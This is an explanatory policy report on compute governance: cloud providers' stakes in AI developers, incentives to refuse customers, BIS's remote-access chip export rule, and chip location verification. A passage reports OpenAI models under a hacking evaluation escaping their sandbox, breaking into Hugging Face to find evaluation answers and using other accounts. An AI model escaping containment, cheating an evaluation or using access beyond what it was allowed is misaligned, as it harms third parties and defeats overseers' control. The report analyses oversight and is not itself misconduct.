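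Contracts for future services are larger still. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reported soon afterwards that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion *backlog*, the revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned.

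Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed that November to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. If the backlog included that whole sum, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about half of it. The backlog had grown to $677 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), and OpenAI's share may have changed since January.

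Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have been very profitable. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, when its planning documents targeted a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth $135 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, the investment added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income, about a fifth of the total.

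### Who else has invested in developers?

Other cloud companies and chip vendors have invested in the developers they supply. The amounts below are what the companies announced or the press reported at the time, and current holdings may be very different.

| Supplier | Developer | Investment | Related purchase of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by November 2024 | At least $4 billion |
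| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion, as reported by January 2025 | At least $3 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion, announced November 2025 | $30 billion |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 | Nvidia chips power the Azure capacity |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion, partly conditional, announced February 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, later raised by $100 billion |
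| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | OpenAI runs many of its models on Nvidia chips |

The first two sets of figures come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law.

Nvidia's investments matter because a chip vendor is one of the few outside firms that could refuse to supply a hyperscaler, and a vendor that owns part of a developer is less independent of it. Developers can also hold stakes in vendors. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, on the condition that OpenAI deployed AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose.

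Lenders increasingly have money at risk too. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) describes a plan to borrow about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of computing capacity with Broadcom chips. A separate company would buy the equipment and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and lenders would rely on Anthropic's long-term payments. A long suspension could therefore threaten loan repayments as well as the cloud company's profits.

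Some smaller cloud companies may depend on one developer even more than Microsoft does. Oracle had a backlog of $455 billion at the end of August 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from it. If the backlog included the whole contract, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of it. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, reported a backlog of $55.6 billion that September. Its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion, equal to about 40% of that backlog.

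### What rights come with the shares?

The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships in January 2024. Its staff found that the cloud companies had more influence and information than ordinary suppliers, though the report often conceals which company held which right:

- *Consultation.* At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
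- *Business information.* Cloud companies received confidential financial data. One saw the developer's weekly revenue trends.
- *Technical information.* Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology. In at least one, employees could work inside the other company, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how.
- *Spending.* Developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the FTC calls circular spending.

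Providers' formal control over developers was weaker. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, though a company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information and that there would be regular meetings, partly about safety and security. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

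An investor with these rights may know far more about a developer's work than billing records show. It could ask about a missing evaluation before the developer reserved its next cluster. But the FTC mainly describes commercial uses of the information, such as planning data centres and helping cloud companies build their own models. A provider would need contractual permission or a legal duty before it could use confidential details to enforce a safety rule.

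### When would refusing a customer pay?

The following inequality illustrates the provider's choice. It leaves out reputation, ethics and much else, and does not describe any particular company. A provider that cares only about money refuses to serve a non-compliant developer when:

*p × F + H > M + s × D*

Here:

- *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the provider for continuing to serve the developer;
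- *F* is the penalty;
- *H* is the provider's expected share of any harm that a refusal would prevent;
- *M* is the profit margin the provider would lose by refusing;
- *s* is the fraction of the developer it owns; and
- *D* is the fall in the developer's total value that a refusal would cause.

Suppose a developer pays a provider $30 billion a year and the provider's margin is 30%, or $9 billion. Suspending the developer for one month then costs the provider $750 million. If the provider owns no shares in the developer, expects to bear none of the harm, and is certain to be penalized for not suspending, the penalty must exceed $750 million to make suspension worthwhile. If the chance of a penalty is only 10%, the penalty must exceed $7.5 billion.

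Now suppose the provider owns 24% of a developer worth $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is invented, but the percentage matches Microsoft's holding in OpenAI. Every 1% fall in the developer's value would cost the provider $2.4 billion, more than three times its lost margin.

| Fall in the developer's value | Provider's total loss from refusing | Penalty needed if certain | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% |
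|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 1% | $3.15 billion | $3.15 billion | $6.3 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 5% | $12.75 billion | $12.75 billion | $25.5 billion | $127.5 billion |

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have capped related penalties for cluster operators at $10 million, which this provider would earn back in about ten hours. Even if the provider was certain of being caught, a penalty as large as TD Bank's $3.1 billion would be slightly too small to deter it if suspension cut the developer's value by 1%.

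The $750 million estimate could be too low. It is based on the provider's costs falling by 70% of its revenue during the suspension, but the provider has already paid for the chips and buildings. If its costs fell by only 10% of revenue, mainly from using less electricity, one idle month would cost it $2.25 billion. The developer might also move its next contract to a rival provider, though a rule that bound every provider would reduce that threat.

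On the other hand, the provider might rent the chips to someone else. One cloud company told the FTC that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. In early 2026, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was rationing chips and that its chief financial officer thought Azure could grow faster with more of them. During such a shortage, a provider might lose very little margin by refusing a developer if other customers could use the same cluster at short notice.

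Microsoft has turned business away before. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Satya Nadella told analysts in 2025 that he felt better the day after each refusal and did not want all of the company's demand to be for one service. His reasons were commercial, but the refusals show that a large provider does not have to accept every order.

### Does owning shares make a provider more careful?

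An investor also loses money if its developer causes a disaster. Suppose a missed safety test creates a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of the $1 trillion developer. The provider's 24% stake would lose $120 billion in the accident, which makes the average loss $1.2 billion. The provider would therefore give up $750 million of margin to avoid the risk, even without a penalty, as long as the suspension itself did not hurt the share price.

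If the suspension cut the developer's value by 1%, however, the provider would lose $3.15 billion by acting, so it would act only if the chance of the accident were above about 2.6%. A larger stake would not change that threshold much, because it would increase the provider's losses from both the suspension and the accident.

A provider that owns shares in a developer has interests close to those of the other shareholders, so if they have decided that a risk is worth taking, the provider will often agree. Shareholders also usually lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm an accident does to everyone else. A safety rule is most useful when the developer's owners would profit from a risk that falls mainly on other people, and a provider that is one of those owners is then a poor judge of whether to allow it.

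A better argument for shareholding is that it lets providers press developers privately. A provider that owns shares can ask for a delay or an extra test without switching off a cluster or alarming the stock market. It has so little to lose by asking that it may do so on evidence too weak to justify a suspension. But the developer can ignore the request, and a regulator can't tell whether the provider made one. A law could require the provider to report unresolved safety concerns to the regulator, so that private pressure did not replace enforcement.

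Ownership could also make providers unfair to other developers. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships might make a cloud company more likely to limit compute for its partner's rivals. A provider that could enforce safety requirements might be lenient with its partner and strict with a competitor, and defend both decisions as careful judgement.

### What have providers done in practice?

The few cases so far give little reason to expect investors to be strict. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board reviewing it first. It initially denied this, then confirmed it to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider and an investor in the company, and it was also using the model in a product it wanted to be competitive.

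In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the people, compute, data and rights to continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared. The episode showed that a provider with investments to protect may put continuity ahead of a board's attempt to discipline management. It did not test whether Microsoft would enforce a safety rule, because the board had not described the dispute as one about safety.

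The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came closer to testing whether providers would be strict. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, with their usual safety refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the evaluation. They also used accounts on four other services, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*.

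One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform where developers run AI software. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models gained access to the account before the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief said that Modal itself had not been hacked and that the customer had left a way in that anyone could use.

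OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and blocked researchers from using it. No law required providers to act, and there are no known public reports that a cloud company or chip vendor restricted OpenAI's compute. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of leniency, since a provider could have acted privately, and OpenAI's own response may have made restrictions seem unnecessary.

Microsoft's accounts show $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that included the break-in, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. That increase makes a long, general suspension unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a brief or partial one.

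Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that switching off safeguards was a human decision. A provider could have asked about that decision and demanded proof of better isolation before supplying compute for another test of this kind. It would have had little time to intervene during the attack, which lasted about four and a half days.

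Members of Congress responded with a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. According to Thubron, the bill would let US officials slow or shut down powerful models they considered a public threat. Officials would make that decision, rather than companies that profit from the model.

### Lessons from auditors and credit-rating agencies

Company auditors and credit-rating agencies also judge the companies that pay them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

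The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many non-audit services to their audit clients. It also required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, gave independent directors the power to hire the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Separate rules already prohibited auditors from owning shares in their clients. By that standard, a cloud company that owns shares in a developer would be disqualified from enforcing safety requirements on it.

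EU law also requires an audit firm to discuss its independence with a client's audit committee if that client is an important one and has provided more than 15% of the firm's fees for three years running. OpenAI accounts for 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue, which is below that level, but it would be well above a 15% threshold based on Microsoft's backlog.

Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average until it too began charging issuers, and then the gap disappeared.

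Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage securities that soon failed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. In 2010, Congress required annual inspections of the agencies and a stricter separation between their sales staff and analysts. It also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a public board would assign an agency to each complex new security. The SEC never adopted such a system, and issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

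An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors can work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

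### Which remedies would suit compute?

A regulator can't assign cloud companies to developers at random, because they plan specialised clusters together years ahead. It could instead assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a common fee. A provider would then check a certificate from an auditor that neither it nor the developer had hired.

Banning providers from owning shares in their customers would remove one conflict of interest, but providers would still depend on those customers for revenue. A ban would also force providers to sell enormous holdings. Governments could more easily require providers to publish their stakes in developers and how much of their revenue and backlog comes from each large developer. A regulator could inspect the most dependent providers more often.

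Separate sales and compliance departments would probably help less. At least one cloud company said publicly that different teams handled its investment and its cloud contract with the same developer. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies they studied saw investments and cloud contracts as linked. Senior executives also answer to shareholders for the combined result.

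Penalties should grow with the size of the contract. US export law, which is meant to protect national security rather than AI safety, allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. For the $30 billion contract, a penalty of twice one month's revenue would be $5 billion. The expected penalty would exceed the $750 million of lost margin if the chance of being penalized were above 15%. If the developer's value would also fall by 1%, the chance would have to be above 63%.

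A clear rule could make a penalty almost certain for a provider that served a developer whose certificate had expired. The regulator could detect this by comparing its list of valid certificates with providers' billing records. The law could also protect providers' margins by making developers keep paying for reserved compute while they lacked a certificate.

Neither measure would protect the value of the provider's shares. If a suspension cut the developer's value by 5%, even a $5 billion penalty that the provider was sure to face would be too small to outweigh the loss on those shares. For providers that are the largest shareholders, the regulator itself would need the power to order a suspension, with daily penalties for defiance and personal liability for executives who ignored the order. Developers that train models in their own data centres would need direct supervision.

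## What must chip sellers find out about their customers' customers?

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies that sell advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States to find out who will rent the computing power. This export control is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting large numbers of chips they can't freely buy. It doesn't require anyone to ask whether a model is safe.

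Earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China.

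### When does a seller need a licence?

A seller needs a licence from BIS if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to chips with an *aggregate TPP* of more than 12 million. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

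A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a customer from elsewhere trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. Otherwise a Chinese company could pay a foreign firm to train its models.

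Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve covered companies from the rest.

BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts data centres that supply covered companies with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that also generates text or images doesn't qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use the exemption, because BIS states in its explanation of the rule that existing operators of such recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

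### Two layers of checks

Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to a data centre in Finland. The server maker must check the data centre and find out how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership by people or companies from the restricted countries. If the data centre rents 300 of the chips to a reseller, and the reseller's customer belongs to a Chinese company, the sale needs a licence, because 223 B300s pass the threshold.

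The seller can't avoid the duty by failing to ask. Under US export rules, *knowledge* includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The presumption gives sellers a reason to demand information about a data centre's customers, and gives the data centre a reason to collect it. It also lets a seller screen customers it never meets. But the seller still depends on the data centre's honesty, and the data centre may depend on a reseller's. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that several customers may share the same machines and jobs may move between sites, so even an honest operator may struggle to say who used which machines.

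Sellers must keep records of what they learn, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could use these records to check whether a seller had ignored an obvious warning sign, such as a newly formed company that rents 1,000 chips and has no clear owner.

### What happens after the sale?

A data centre might have no covered customers when it buys its chips and take on a large one a year later. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it, even if it had no part in the original sale. A seller that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in writing and tell it to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

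Operators already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

After the sale, then, the data centre operator does most of the work. The chip seller can still influence the operator only through the next order, but that influence may be considerable if the operator wants newer chips and few companies sell them.

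### Five countries, and a gap at home

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

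An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. The American company still needs a licence under the remote-access control if it rents too many of those chips to a Chinese customer.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States because BIS based it on export law, and chips that go from a US seller to a US data centre have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 of them in Texas without triggering the new licence requirement. This gap seems odd if the aim is to keep computing power from particular companies, though the government can investigate a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia.

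### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

It takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold. These chips could not train a frontier model in any useful time:

1. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second.
2. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 300,000 trillion, or 3 × 10^17, operations per second.
3. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 333 million seconds, or ten and a half years.

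| Size of training run | Where the figure comes from | Time at the BIS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | Reporting threshold in Biden's executive order for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 4 days |
| 10^25 operations | Threshold for extra duties in the EU's AI Act | Just over a year |
| 10^26 operations | General reporting threshold in Biden's executive order | 10.6 years |

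A developer could roughly halve these times by using 8-bit arithmetic, but five years would still be too long. The clusters covered by Biden's order and California's vetoed bill were about 130 times as powerful.

Such a low threshold makes more sense as a way to deny computing capacity to particular companies than as a response only to the danger of new frontier models. With several hundred chips, a company can adapt an existing model, train a specialised one or run a capable model for many users. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models that could support foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies, for example in developing weapons or in cyber-espionage.

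The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer can use, not how much it has used or for what. The new rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, along with its security conditions for model weights. A seller has to ask who rents the chips, but not how well anyone protects the models trained on them.

### Can BIS control a service?

BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends no hardware, software or technology to the customer. According to WilmerHale, BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over foreign companies' access to American chips through the cloud. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so critics can ask how BIS can now impose similar controls if it needed the bill to do so.

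BIS can reply that it is still controlling chips. Export law has long allowed it to require a licence based on who will use an item and for what. Its regulations also count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. On this view, a data centre that begins serving a large Chinese customer has changed the use of its chips.

That argument is strongest for new shipments, because the seller is exporting a physical product and BIS is asking about its use. It is weaker for chips that an operator imported lawfully and has always rented to the same Chinese company, because the chips haven't moved and their use hasn't changed. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specifically identify which existing prohibition would require these operators to get a licence.

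The rule was also controversial within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but export law leaves companies few ways to challenge it in court.

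### Was the rental business illegal all along?

BIS also says that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. A rule from that year restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. BIS now interprets those words to cover a data centre if such a company bought the chips or remotely uses more than 50% of the total computing power. It encourages companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves.

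The two tests can give opposite answers. The cases below are invented and assume that someone else bought the chips.

| Data centre | Covered companies' use | New 12 million TPP test | Older 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | One company uses 600 | Below the threshold, at 9.5 million | Licence needed |
| 10,000 H100s | Several companies use 4,900 between them | Licence needed, at 77.6 million | No licence needed |
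| 100,000 H100s | One company uses 1,000 | Licence needed, at 15.8 million | No licence needed |

BIS's interpretation is plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, since it would be strange to say that its chips were not "for" that customer. But the 2023 rule didn't say that "for an entity" included renting, as National Law Review points out, and BIS's own guidance suggested that export controls didn't cover providing computing capacity. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* that when BIS later corrected the 2023 rules, it didn't discuss whether further controls might cover customers who rented computing power to develop large AI models.

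Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A seller that relied on the earlier guidance has a strong argument that it had no fair warning of the 50% line, but it may not want to use that argument against the agency that licenses its exports. For many companies, it will be safer to stop serving Chinese customers altogether, even those the rules allow them to serve. If a safety regulator reinterpreted a rule this way, providers would probably also drop any developer whose position was unclear.

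### What has Nvidia told its customers?

Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit by the time BIS announced the rule. On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had orally told cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to clients from outside China. Nvidia has not confirmed the instruction. It has also reportedly shortened its list of approved buyers in Asia and carried out inspections.

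If the report is accurate, Nvidia's limit closely matched the older test as BIS now interprets it, because a data centre that sold 51% of its capacity to other clients could not have a Chinese company as its majority user. The match isn't exact, since share of sales can differ from share of computing power. For example, a large customer with a discount might use more than half the chips while providing less than half the revenue.

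Complying with the 51% limit would not be enough under the November rule. A data centre that rented 49% of its chips to Chinese companies would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold once it had about 1,550 H100s, which is small for a commercial AI data centre. Nvidia would have to ask how many chips each group of customers uses, as well as their share of the total.

The report also suggests that a chip vendor can influence how its customers run their businesses even if it doesn't own their data centres. A cloud company that ignored Nvidia might not get the next generation of chips. But an oral instruction is hard to audit. A regulator would have no text to compare with the cloud company's sales, and two customers might remember different limits.

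Katten recommends a more formal arrangement, in which data centres' contracts ban use or resale by restricted companies and include rights to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract. An operator with these rights could answer a chip seller's questions about its customers, and could suspend or drop a customer if the answers revealed a problem. The same clauses would be useful under a safety rule, because the operator could suspend a customer that lacked the required certificate.

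### Does screening by sellers work?

Prosecutions show that determined buyers can get past sellers' checks. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final recipients of servers. The authorities later said the case involved about $390 million of transactions. That October, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The participants falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

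Inspections can fail too. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegations are true, some of the people involved worked for the seller, so a rule that relies on the seller to ask questions would not have stopped them.

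These cases can't show what share of chips smugglers divert. More prosecutions might mean more smuggling or better policing, and nobody knows how many schemes succeeded unnoticed. The prosecutions do show that a signed statement about the final user is weak evidence when the buyer is willing to lie.

Racks of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sell for much more in China than elsewhere. If sellers' checks had no effect, traders would keep buying racks abroad and reselling them in China until the price difference was little more than the cost of transport. The reported sales and higher prices suggest that export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese buyers without keeping them out. The price gap also reflects the strength of Chinese demand and the risk of punishment, so it doesn't measure the effect of sellers' checks alone.

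A higher chip price matters for national security because a company with a fixed budget can buy fewer chips. It would do less to enforce a safety rule, because a developer that paid twice as much would train more slowly or train a smaller model but would have no more reason to test the model properly.

Checking remote users may work better than checking where chips go, because a rented chip stays in a known data centre whose operator bills for every hour. An inspector can return there and compare the customer list with the bills, but a seller can't visit the building where a smuggled chip ends up. Customers can still hide behind a reseller or a company with false owners, and the November rule is too new for anyone to know how often they will. The price of smuggled chips in China may also rise, since companies that can no longer rent may try harder to buy.

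### If the question were about safety

A safety rule could use the same structure. A chip seller would have to ask whether a data centre operator rented large clusters only to developers with valid certificates. If the operator wouldn't answer, the seller would presume that it rented them to uncertified developers too. The seller would also tell the operator in writing that serving an uncertified developer later was forbidden.

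This would work best if the data centre could look up each developer's certificate on an official list. If the law made sellers ask whether each developer was "safe", honest data centres would often have to say they didn't know, and the presumption would then block sales to them. In practice, sellers would probably accept a standard form with the right box ticked, as telephone companies accepted worthless robocall plans.

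Safety checks would also go out of date sooner than checks on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, which seldom change. A developer may start a riskier training run months after the data centre bought its chips, and the developer's certificate might cover only the previous run. The seller would have no reason to ask again until the next order, so the data centre would have to do the continuing checks. The seller's questions would mainly confirm that the data centre had a system for doing them.

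If the threshold were 100,000 H100s instead of 758, very few customers would need checks, and sellers could investigate each one properly. Developers might still order a cluster through a contractor, so a safety rule would need to cover firms that train models on another company's behalf, as the November rule does.

The largest change would be in whom the rule covers. BIS's rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and its five-country licence requirement exempts American companies. If a safety condition applied only to exports, most leading American developers could therefore avoid it by training at home. To cover them, Congress would have to regulate domestic chip sales and rentals through an AI safety law rather than another export control.

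## Could chipmakers and foundries enforce a rule after a chip is installed?

If a vendor can only threaten to refuse the next order, it has little influence over a developer whose cluster is already complete. Vendors keep other kinds of influence after a sale, but most work slowly, and they usually affect everyone who uses the data centre.

### What hold does a vendor keep?

| Hold | How fast it works | Who is affected | Example of use |
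|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | Within a day if the software checks for a valid licence, otherwise as fast as a lawsuit | The data-centre owner and its customers | Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several users slows down without a valid licence |
| Driver and firmware updates | Months, because the chips keep working | Everyone who uses the machines | Intel's driver downloads stopped working in Russia in 2022, and Intel later restored them |
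| Warranty and repair | Months or years, as parts fail | The data-centre owner | US toolmakers withdrew service staff from some Chinese chip factories in 2022 |
| Future allocation | At the next order | The data-centre owner and its future customers | Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to limit their sales to Chinese clients |
| Functions built into the chip | Seconds to weeks, depending on the design | Possibly a single cluster | Nvidia sold graphics cards from 2021 that slowed down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum |

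None of these examples involved AI safety, and they vary in how much they could affect a frontier developer. Nvidia's licence for its consumer graphics drivers has banned most data-centre use since 2017, but a breach only gives Nvidia grounds to sue and doesn't stop the machines. The chip-sharing software does respond to a missing licence, but frontier developers generally don't need it because they use whole chips.

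Withholding updates could make a safety problem worse, because a cluster without security patches would still train models and its weights would be easier to steal. The vendor may also owe its customers the updates. When Intel restored downloads in Russia, it said driver updates were part of its warranty obligations.

Refusing repairs would take too long to stop a training run. Meta reported about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on roughly 16,000 H100s. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost less than 1.5% of its chips. Servicing matters more for the complicated machines that make chips. The Match Act, a bill on exports of chipmaking equipment, originally would have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on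 Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would now require them to get US permission first.

The Ethereum limit is the closest precedent for a safety rule because it applied to only one kind of work. It was also fragile, since Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that switched it off on one model of card.

A vendor would have trouble aiming any of these measures at one developer, because it doesn't know which of a cloud company's chips that developer is renting. The cloud company has that information and can stop the developer's job itself. After-sale controls would therefore help most where the cloud company refuses to cooperate, or where the developer owns the data centre.

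### How can a chip show where it is?

Export officials want to know whether a chip is still in the country to which the seller shipped it. *Location verification* can answer this by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a *landmark server*, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, as in hardware attestation.
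3. The server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 km.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be more than 1,500 km from Singapore, which rules out China's Hainan Island, nearly 2,000 km away. It is probably within 1,000 km, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. Servers in other cities can narrow the area further.

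A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests using the delay as a first check and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when the result looks wrong. The method also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, since they have to be running to reply.

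IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari reports that it would need several dozen landmark servers and rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. A version built into the hardware to resist tampering still needs research.

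Critics doubt that the software is reliable enough. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location methods are brittle and untested at scale. Replying to similar objections from Nvidia, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips, so even an imperfect check would deter the biggest schemes.

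That reply is convincing for smuggling, where a check that catches some shipments is better than none. For AI safety, the difficulty is that a chip can be where it should be and still be training a dangerous model. A complete map of chips could help a safety regulator find large undeclared clusters, but the regulator would then have to ask what they were being used for.

### Nvidia's tracking software

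In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program with built-in location checks, to help customers monitor their chips. Shortly before the launch, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software as optional and said customers would install it themselves. The software estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. The company planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older ones.

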